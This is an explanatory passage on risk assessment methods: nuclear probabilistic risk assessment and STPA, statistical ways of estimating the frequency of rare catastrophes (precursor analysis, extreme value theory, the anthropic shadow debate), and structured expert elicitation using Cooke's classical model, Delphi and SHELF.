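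Rasmussen's team had not foreseen this exact sequence, and had studied a different make of reactor. But it had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and both were central to the accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission paid too little attention to both in its research and rules.

Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the commission's chairman considered PRA important for reviewing licences, assessing new designs and deciding what to inspect. A 1990 study of five plants drew on 15 more years of data and produced results similar to those of the 1975 study, though it found the plants somewhat safer.

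American regulators now use PRA alongside older rules that require a plant to withstand a fixed list of accidents. Since 1995, the commission's policy has been to use PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allow. Guidance from 1998 explains how a plant's owner can use it to support a proposed change to the plant's licence, and guidance from 2004 explains how to judge whether an assessment is good enough for this purpose. Bartel reports that, as of 2016, the commission had not acted on a 2012 proposal to reorganise its rules around risk and expected any such change to be gradual. This caution is reasonable because the older rules still protect the public if the probabilities turn out to be wrong, though PRA can expose weaknesses that a fixed list of accidents would miss.

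### Human error, fires and earthquakes

In a fault tree, a human error is one more cause with its own probability, like the technician's mistake at the chemical plant. Rasmussen's team found that human error, testing and maintenance were important in roughly half of the safety systems it analysed. After a large pipe break, for example, operators had to realign the emergency cooling system partway through, and their mistakes largely determined how often the system would fail. But the Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that data on human error were sparse and that some of its figures were based on judgement.

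People are harder to model than pumps because they respond to what they think is happening. An assessment can overestimate risk if it ignores their ability to adapt. When a fire damaged the controls at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, the staff improvised repairs and shut the reactors down safely. Lewis and colleagues called failing to credit such adaptability a major source of overestimated risk. An assessment can also underestimate risk if it misses some of the mistakes people could make. Analysts can easily include an operator who forgets to start a pump, since the tree already contains the pump, but they are less likely to think of one who switches off a working pump because an instrument is misleading, as happened at Three Mile Island.

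Fires, floods and earthquakes add another difficulty because they can damage many parts at once. Analysts usually estimate how often an event of each size occurs and how likely each part is to survive it, then recalculate the trees with the new failure probabilities. Suppose an earthquake strong enough to damage the chemical plant occurs on average once in 10,000 years and has an even chance of destroying all three pumps. Such earthquakes would cause an explosion once in 20,000 years, more than four times as often as the pump failures calculated earlier, so an analysis that covered only mechanical breakdowns would miss most of the risk.

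Rasmussen's team concluded that earthquakes, floods, tornadoes and aircraft crashes added little risk because designers had already allowed for them. But it could not fully confirm that the two plants it checked met their own earthquake standards. Lewis's group was not convinced that the risk from earthquakes or fires was small. Bartel reports that the Browns Ferry fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Researchers have since developed separate assessments for fires, earthquakes and floods. The tsunami that disabled emergency power at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 was another common cause. Rasmussen's team left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

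### What the trees assume

PRA assumes that analysts know how often parts fail. In 1975 reactors had not run for long enough to provide this information, so Rasmussen's team borrowed much of it from coal-fired power stations, chemical plants and other industries. The plausible range for many of the failure rates spanned a factor of 10 or 100. The team had a computer pick a random value for each rate from its range, calculate the result and repeat this many times, which gave a range for the final answer. This method handles imprecise rates well, but it cannot correct for a pump that behaves differently in the heat and steam of an accident if nobody has tested it under those conditions.

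The method also assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail. The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that nobody could prove its list complete, but it gave a good reason to think the gaps were small. A large release of radioactive material requires melted fuel, and fuel can melt in only a few ways, so the team could work backward from these. Lewis and colleagues agreed that completeness was impossible in principle, and thought the practical test was whether analysts could show that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. This is easier to show for a reactor, where the danger comes from one well-understood source, than for a system whose possible harms nobody has fully identified.

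Trees also simplify the events they include. Each fork allows only success or failure, but a real valve may leak and a fire can be any size. Rasmussen's team usually counted partial failures as complete ones, which errs on the side of caution.

### An alternative: STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly because accidents can happen when no part has broken. It treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including operators, software and managers, with the commands each one gives and the information each one receives. For every command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to:

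- leave it out;
- give it when it is not wanted;
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things, such as a faulty sensor or a mistaken belief about the state of the plant.

Suppose software at the chemical plant starts the backup pumps only when the main pump stops completely. The main pump slows without stopping, and the vessel overheats. Every part has worked as specified, so a fault tree built from part failures would not include this accident. An analyst using STPA would probably find it by asking what happens if the command to start the backup pumps never comes. Similarly, if analysts of the Three Mile Island reactor had asked when it would be dangerous to switch off the cooling pumps, and why an operator might do so, they would have had a good chance of noticing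 the misleading valve indicator. That is easy to say in hindsight, though, and an analysis of a whole reactor would produce a very long list of other dangerous commands.

STPA does not assign probabilities, so it cannot show which entries on that list matter most. Someone using it might well notice that one technician services both backup pumps, but would not learn that this accounts for more than nine-tenths of the risk from a breakdown of the main pump, or that a third pump would hardly reduce that risk. STPA also could not have shown Rasmussen's team that small pipe breaks mattered more than large ones.

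An organisation can use STPA to look for scenarios and PRA to rank them. An analyst can add a software flaw or a misleading instrument to a fault tree once someone has thought of it, but giving it a probability is difficult. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but a flaw in a program is either there or not, and it causes trouble only under particular conditions. Any probability for it mostly expresses the analyst's uncertainty. PRA therefore loses much of its advantage where software and human decisions cause most of the danger, because its numbers depend less on records of failure and more on judgement.

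## Estimating how often something happens when it rarely or never has

An event tree starts with an event whose frequency the analyst is assumed to know. For a pump breakdown, the frequency comes from maintenance records. There are few or no records of nuclear wars or of pandemics that kill a billion people, and analysts cannot break such events down into failures of mechanical parts. They can still learn something from how long the world has gone without the event, from near misses and from smaller events of the same kind. If the event would have ended humanity, they can also use the fact that humans still exist.

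### Counting quiet years

Suppose an event happens at a constant average rate of λ times a year, and each year is independent of the others. The probability of getting through T years without one is e^(−λT). To set an upper limit on the rate, analysts often look for the value at which such a quiet record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3 / T

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, 81 years ago, so the upper limit on the rate is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year. At any higher rate, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be less than one in twenty. The upper limit is a poor estimate of the rate itself, because lower rates fit the record better.

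For a best guess, an analyst can turn to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible rate seemed before anyone looked at the record, and multiplies it by the probability of the record at that rate. Statisticians who want to avoid favouring any particular answer often use the Jeffreys prior, which weights each rate by 1/√λ. After T quiet years the weights are proportional to

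λ^(−1/2) × e^(−λT)

and the average rate works out at 0.5/T. (After k events it would be (k + 0.5)/T.) For nuclear weapons this gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6 per cent a year, a sixth of the upper limit.

The answer depends on the prior. The last two rows of the table use exponential priors for the rate, one for a hypothetical pessimist and one for a hypothetical optimist.

| Prior | Estimate after 81 quiet years | 95% upper limit |
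|---|---|---|
| All rates equally plausible | 1.2% a year | 3.7% a year |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Pessimist, who expected 5% a year | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Optimist, who expected 0.1% a year | 0.09% | 0.28% |

The record cut the pessimist's estimate by a factor of five. It barely changed the estimate of the optimist, who had already expected a long quiet period. Their estimates started a factor of 50 apart and are still a factor of 11 apart, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from what they believed beforehand.

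The estimate also depends on the starting date. The 81 years begin just after the bombing of Japan. An analyst who starts instead at the first nuclear test, three weeks before Hiroshima, has to include the bombing. If it counts as one event, the Jeffreys estimate becomes 1.5/81, or 1.9 per cent a year, three times the earlier estimate.

The assumption of a constant rate is harder to defend. The danger during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was surely greater than in an ordinary week of 1995, and the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine. Studies of nuclear war risk therefore look at crises and false alarms as well as quiet years.

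Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event's rate is below 1 in 1,000 a year takes 3,000 years of records without the event. For machines, analysts can pool records. 100 reactors running for 30 years provide 3,000 reactor-years, but pooling them assumes that the reactors are much alike. A single plant's record provides very little evidence. Garrick and Johnson (2015), in *Employing the Risk Sciences to Improve the Performance of Complex Engineered Systems*, describe an assessment of one American reactor that estimated core damage at about once in 4,300 years. Thirty years without core damage there would hardly change that estimate.

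### Learning from near misses

Meltdowns happen too rarely for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them, but failures that could have contributed to one are fairly common. An event that completes part of the sequence leading to a disaster is called a precursor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed precursors since the summer of 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Lewis and his fellow reviewers had recommended something similar in 1978, months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

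American law requires nuclear plants to report every failure of a safety function. The NRC's analysts screen the reports and enter the serious ones into a probabilistic model of the plant. They treat whatever went wrong as certain, leave everything else at its usual probability of failure, and recalculate the chance of damage to the reactor core.

This calculation can take two forms. Suppose the main cooling pump at the chemical plant from the previous section breaks down and the backup works. The event's score is the probability that the backup would have failed, about 1 in 900. For a reactor, the NRC calls this score the conditional core damage probability.

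Suppose the main pump runs all year, but technicians discover that backup pump A was broken the whole time, for a reason that did not affect pump B. The chance of an explosion that year was 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, instead of the usual chance of about 1 in 90,000. The score is the increase, about 9 in 100,000.

According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million. A score of 1 in 10,000 makes it "important" and 1 in 1,000 makes it "significant". To estimate how often core damage occurs across the industry, analysts can add up the scores and divide by the years of operation:

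frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years

For the programme's first report, released in 1982, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). They estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about once in 430 reactor-years, which was 46 times the estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study*. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to about once in 6,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures.

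The nuclear industry's reviewers argued that the first estimate was thirty times too high. Their correction would make it once in about 13,000 years, fairly close to the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate. But according to NRC (1983), the industry's team counted years of operation into 1982 and left out the precursors from 1979 to 1982, an omission that would lower the estimate. The team also factored in the expected effect of repairs made after Three Mile Island. That is reasonable in a forecast, but it does not show that the estimate for the 1970s was wrong.

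The formula has an upward bias because it can count the same danger twice. At the chemical plant, an explosion requires the main pump and the backup to fail together. Breakdowns of the main pump add to the sum because the backup might also have failed, and faults in the backup add to it because the main pump might also have failed. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared the simple sum with three alternative formulas on data from 1990 to 1993. It could not measure any formula's error because nobody knows the true frequency.

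The most serious American precursor of recent decades was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in February 2002 that leaking coolant had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only the stainless steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The owner concluded that the leak had probably lasted six to eight years. Later that year the owner found that debris could have blocked the intake that supplies the emergency pumps after a leak, and would have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

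NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) considers all three faults together over one year. Its most important scenario is a large break in the lid, followed by a blocked intake that the operators cannot overcome:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

Other scenarios bring the total to about 6 in 1,000. The blocked intake alone would have scored only a few in a million because large reactor leaks are rare, but the corroded lid made the blockage far more dangerous.

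Much of this score rests on judgement. The 0.03 depends partly on experts' opinions about how fast the cavity grew. The 0.2 is the geometric mean of a range of estimates, a kind of average that Lewis and colleagues had ridiculed. Using an ordinary average here would have made little difference. Other assumptions about the intake moved the total from about 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10.

As of July 2024, the NRC had recorded no significant precursor since Davis-Besse. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for the decade from 2015, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of the 74, both involving a loss of outside electricity, account for about 65 per cent of the decade's total risk from precursors. Because one bad event can outweigh dozens of minor ones, a falling count is weak evidence of falling risk. Sattison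 also warned against inferring long-term trends from the programme's reports, because the screening rules and models had changed so much. Some later changes, such as including earthquakes from 2018, would have raised the scores.

The method's main weakness is that its scores come from the kind of model they are meant to check. If the model leaves out a route to disaster, an event on that route may score nothing. Precursors can still be useful warnings when their scores are rough. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, eighteen months before one stuck open at Three Mile Island. The programme later scored the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000. Today the NRC sends its analyses to plant owners so that they can learn from them.

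### Extrapolating from smaller events

A town that wants a wall high enough for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood may have only 60 years of river levels. Extreme value theory offers a way to extend such a record. The analyst chooses a high threshold, u, and looks only at how far the largest events exceed it. For most common distributions, these excesses come closer to one family of curves as the threshold rises. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution:

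P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape, which determines how quickly larger events become rarer. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. If it is zero, the probability of larger events falls exponentially. If it is positive, the tail is "heavy", so events far larger than any on record remain fairly plausible.

Engineers usually want the return level, the size that events exceed once in m years on average. If events pass the threshold λ times a year, it is

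x = u + (σ/ξ) × [(λm)^ξ − 1]

Suppose the town's river rises above 5 metres once every two years on average, and σ is 0.5 metres. The return levels then depend on the shape:

| Shape ξ | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.6 m | 7.3 m |
| 0 | 7.0 m | 8.1 m |
| 0.1 | 7.4 m | 9.3 m |

Sixty years would contain only about 30 floods above the threshold, too few to tell these three shapes apart. Their estimates differ by less than a metre for the 100-year flood but by two metres for the 1,000-year flood. A lower threshold would include more floods, but the theory might not hold for them.

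When ξ is positive, the far end of the curve follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same factor:

frequency of at least x = frequency of at least x₀ × (x/x₀)^(−α)

The tail exponent α equals 1/ξ, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. In a hypothetical example, events that kill at least a million people happen five times a century, or 0.05 times a year. A billion deaths is a thousand times as many. If the exponent is 1, the estimated frequency of events that kill at least a billion is 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year. If the exponent is 0.5, the analyst divides by the square root of 1,000 instead and gets about 1 in 630 a year.

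Five events are too few to show which exponent is right. If the best estimate were 1, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 2. The frequency of a billion-death event could then be from about 1 in 190 to 1 in 28 million a year, even if the analyst knew the rate of million-death events exactly.

A power law also has no upper limit, but an event can't kill more people than are alive. With an exponent of 0.5, the formula predicts an event with ten billion deaths once in 2,000 years, which is more than the world's population. Above some size, events must therefore be rarer than the power law predicts, but data on smaller events don't show where this begins. Without a limit, an exponent of 1 or less makes the expected number of deaths infinite, which is a problem for cost-benefit analysis.

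In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) fitted a power law to battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In the notation used here, the exponent was about 0.53, which means a very heavy tail. If this pattern continued, there would be an even chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within roughly 1,300 years. Clauset acknowledged that nobody should expect the pattern to hold that long.

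Scholars disagree about whether the pattern has already changed. Some, notably the psychologist Steven Pinker, argue that great wars have become less likely since 1945. Clauset found that a steady process could easily produce both the world wars and the calmer decades after them, and that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) found evidence of a break in the same kind of data, most likely in 1950, with smaller wars afterwards.

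Both results can be right about the data, because a test that finds no significant change may have too few wars to detect one. But the forecast depends heavily on whether the pattern changed. If it did, the world wars belong to a different era, and an analyst who leaves them out has hardly any large wars left for estimating how often such wars occur. Neither analysis can show whether a nuclear war would follow the pattern of earlier wars.

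### Evidence from human survival

Even smaller events that could help estimate the risk of human extinction are scarce, but humans have survived for a very long time. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate limits on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. If that chance had been 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 87,000, it would have had about a 10 per cent chance. They therefore conclude that the yearly chance is almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000 and likely to be below 1 in 87,000. The longer survival of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

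These limits fit other evidence, including the extinction rates of mammals and the frequency of mass extinctions. They apply only to dangers that earlier humans also faced. Humans lived for two hundred thousand years without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so that record can't be used to estimate how long people can survive with them.

The objection to this reasoning is that if humans had died out, no one would be here to examine the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), published in SRA's journal, argues that historical records therefore understate the frequency of catastrophes that could have wiped out their observers.

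Their main example is a supervolcano with a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a million years and a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does. Out of 2,000 planets like Earth, about 1,000 would have an eruption, and people would survive on about 100 of those. Observers would therefore remain on about 1,100 planets, including the 1,000 with no eruption, and only 1 in 11 of these planets would have an eruption in its past. The true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

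This gap is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history. They think the problem affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that scientists base those estimates on traces on Earth.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already tried to avoid the problem for disasters that would sterilise a whole region of space, by using the ages of planets as evidence instead of Earth's survival. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck their region. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these disasters happen less often than about once in a billion years.

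Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was no problem to solve. The 5.5 in the volcano example is the wrong comparison for an analyst because it compares a known chance of eruption with what survivors would typically see. The analyst knows what the survivors saw and needs to estimate the chance of eruption.

To see the difference, suppose people have lived through eleven periods of a million years each, with one eruption in that time, and that each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. They want to compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11.

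- Survival is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2.
- Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

Ćirković and colleagues focus on the second of these effects, which is real. Thomas argues that the first outweighs it, and that with a long record the best estimate is close to the observed frequency. This also holds for events that nobody could survive. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should conclude that heads is very unlikely, and a long history without a fatal disaster similarly suggests that such a disaster is very unlikely.

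Some would call the coin comparison unfair because a coin does not kill people who see heads. Thomas replies with an imaginary Martian, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The objection does not apply to the Martian, who could have discovered that life on Earth had died out. The Martian can therefore treat its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts about Earth has the same evidence. The only difference is that one knows "I am the human" and the other "I am the Martian", and Thomas sees no reason why this should affect how common either thinks fatal eruptions are.

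Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also considered the objection that a species might need a long time to develop before it can study its own past, in which case any species that does so will find a long history of survival. They tested several models of this delay and judged that it was unlikely to affect their limits. Thomas goes further and argues that the correction is a mistake because it assumes that humans lasted long enough to become observers, when this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. On this argument, including that evidence restores the original result exactly.

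Thomas's argument still depends on a disputed premise about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers start from the position of someone who does not yet know which person they are. Safer worlds contain more people over their whole history, so on certain assumptions, learning that one lives early in history counts in favour of worlds with fewer people, which are more dangerous. Thomas would apply the ordinary rules of probability to people who already know who and where they are, and not let a puzzle about total population override them. This seems the better starting point, since otherwise even the probability of a coin toss could depend on how many people would later be born as a result.

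For some hazards, scientists can avoid the question by studying causes instead of past effects. Ćirković and colleagues note that telescope searches for asteroids and comets now matter more than counts of craters on Earth for estimating impact risk.

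## Asking experts for probabilities

Analysts cannot observe most hazards as directly as asteroids, so they have to ask experts for many of the numbers in a risk assessment, as they did for the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. A part may be too new to have a track record, or the only real test may be an actual disaster.

Experts tend to estimate probabilities badly without help. Their most common fault is overconfidence, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 530 experts who had stated their uncertainty about quantities in their own fields. About three-quarters failed a standard statistical test of whether the true values fell within their stated ranges as often as their probabilities implied. Another fault is anchoring, which means starting from the first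 number that comes to mind and adjusting it too little. In a meeting, the loudest or most senior person can also sway the others, so that ten opinions provide little more information than one. Structured expert judgement is meant to limit these problems by using a fixed, documented procedure to elicit and combine experts' probabilities.

### Running an elicitation

The organisers first work out which numbers they cannot get from data, and turn each into a question with a definite answer. For example, they might replace "How reliable is the new valve?" with "Of 100 new valves, how many will stick within ten years?" Cooke and colleagues suggest describing an experiment that someone could carry out in principle. They say that getting the questions right usually takes more time than anything else.

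The organisers then choose a panel with a range of views and ask its members to declare any interests. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends a dry run with one or two specialists, who can spot ambiguous wording but should not serve on the panel. The panel gets some training in probability and a few practice questions.

Each expert usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. The expert thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value lies below the first, an even chance that it lies below the second, and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above the third. The analysts then combine the answers and write up the questions, the answers and the experts' reasons, so that outsiders can check them.

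### Cooke's classical model

At Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of combining experts' answers. In his classical model, experts also answer seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In one study of food poisoning, the 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors had tested in 2016 contained *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. A good seed question comes from the experts' own field and requires judgement rather than memory.

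The calibration score measures whether an expert's probabilities match what happened. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. For N seed questions, let sₖ be the share of true answers that fell in bin k and pₖ the share that should have. The analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as D grows.

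An expert could do well on calibration with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers every expert's figures and the true answer, with a margin of 10 per cent at each end. If rₖ is the share of this range that bin k takes up, the score is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

averaged over the seed questions. Someone who spread the probability evenly over the whole range would score zero.

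Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting combination of the experts' judgments on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the best score.

The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Averaging their percentiles instead is a common mistake. If one expert is 90 per cent sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely.

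### A worked example

Suppose two engineers, Ann and Ben, estimate how many of 100 new valves will stick within ten years. They also answer ten seed questions about older valves, which the analyst took from a manufacturer's unpublished records. All the figures are invented.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles for the new valve (5th, 50th, 95th) | 10, 30, 60 | 25, 30, 35 |
| True seed answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
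| D | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.41 | 1.77 |
| Calibration × information | 0.34 | 0.0032 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

Ann's ranges contained eight of the ten true answers, and Ben's only four. To keep the arithmetic short, the information scores assume that both gave the same three figures for every seed question, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ann's bins then take up 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the scale, and her score is

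0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4) = 0.41

Ben's information score is four times Ann's because his ranges are narrower, but her calibration score is about 460 times his. Calibration scores typically vary far more than information scores in this method. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove Ben.

The weights affect the answer most in the tails. Ann gives a 20 per cent chance that more than half the valves will stick, and Ben gives 4 per cent. Equal weights produce a combined figure of 12 per cent, and Cooke's weights produce 20 per cent.

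Ten questions are a small sample, though. If two more of the true answers had fallen within Ben's ranges, one on each side of his median, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his weight about a third.

### Do the weights help?

The alternative to weighting experts by their performance is to give them all the same weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two approaches in 33 studies, and performance weights scored higher in all but one. But this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, a weakness that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also points out in earlier tests.

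Colson and Cooke therefore also used 80 per cent of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

These wins came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, but performance weights roughly doubled the information score. That trade may suit someone who needs a usable estimate of next year's infections, but it is less attractive for a rare catastrophe, where the main danger is a range that doesn't reach the true value.

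The statistician Robert Clemen had tested how well performance weights predict new questions in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke reply that removing single questions is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined probability for each side is 0.5. If an analyst removes one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. The same happens whichever toss is removed, so the test makes sensible weights look worse than they are.

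A second criticism is that most of these tests judge Cooke's method by Cooke's own scores. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) used three other scoring rules on ten seed questions about motor neurone disease. Cooke's weights clearly beat equal weights for accuracy of the central estimate, but the two scored almost the same on the other rules. The study had only three experts, so it is weak evidence either way.

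Performance weights would also be pointless if experts' scores differed only by luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If only luck were involved, about half of the real panels should have had higher average calibration than their typical shuffled version, but 42 did. They estimate that luck could account for the differences in perhaps a fifth of the panels. So some experts are better than others at giving probabilities, at least on questions of the same kind.

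It is harder to find out which experts those are. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the weights of seven experts could each range from zero to 100% depending on which three questions the analysts left out. An expert can also score lower for being exactly right. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges. The one who got four medians exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because an exact hit counts as falling in the bin below the median. They advise against reading much into such differences and recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical workshop.

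Even 15 seed questions may provide less information than their number suggests, because their answers can be related. If an analyst asks about wheat prices in ten countries and a drought raises them all, failing to foresee the drought counts against the expert ten times. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that the usual test could reject up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts when it should reject 5 per cent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

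On this evidence, seed questions are worth the effort where good ones exist, even if they only expose an expert like Ben. Equal weights are a reasonable fallback when the seed questions are few or closely related, or when all the experts do badly on them.

### Agreement through discussion

Cooke's experts may talk beforehand, but a formula combines their answers. Other methods use discussion to improve the answers themselves.

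- **Delphi** keeps the experts anonymous. They answer a questionnaire, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Nobody can dominate, but nobody can question anyone directly either.
- **SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings the experts together with a facilitator. They first give their own figures privately, starting with the lowest and highest plausible values to counter anchoring. They then discuss the differences and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
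- **IDEA** stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts answer alone, discuss the results with a facilitator and then answer again in private. The analyst averages the second answers, so the group does not need to agree.

Discussion can clear up simple misunderstandings. In the study by Williams and colleagues, one of the three experts gave answers that differed sharply from the others' on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of a percentage, and the gap narrowed after they met. SHELF scored better than Cooke's weights on two of the three scoring rules, but its experts were answering the same questions for a second time, after seeing one another's answers.

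The group's ranges also tended to be narrower than those from either formula. Experts should become more certain when they pool their evidence, but they also feel more certain when they have only talked one another into agreement. Only seed questions, whose answers are already known, can show which has happened, so they are useful even to analysts who do not want to weight the experts differently.

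### NUREG-1150

The model for large elicitations is NUREG-1150, the 1990 study that updated the *Reactor Safety Study*. Its analysts needed probabilities for events that nobody had observed at full scale inside a melting reactor. Earlier critics had called for clear principles on the use of experts. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the principles the study adopted, including choosing panels for their diversity of opinion, training experts to avoid common biases, and documenting the process fully. The analysts weighted the members of each panel equally.

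Such panels are expensive, and NUREG-1150 did not use them for every issue. The project's own staff served as the panel for some important issues, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record. This presumably saved time and money, but it meant people working on the model also supplied some of its inputs.

Reviewers complained about more than the choice of experts. Commission staff acknowledged "substantial criticism" over the need for peer review in a briefing. The commission published a second draft in June 1989 and appointed a committee chaired by Herbert Kouts to examine it, while the American Nuclear Society set up another. The commissioners received both final reports in August 1990, with Taylor (1990), *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, so this round of review took over a year. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, which came partly from laboratories that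 worked on the study, lists the formal elicitation process among the study's major contributions.

### Hazards with no comparable cases

Cooke's model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target. This is plausible when the seed questions resemble the target. Hanea and Nane describe an elicitation about a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, where the seed questions covered the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the same species. No past cases resemble human extinction this closely.

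Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a different design in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants had incentives both to forecast well and to persuade one another.

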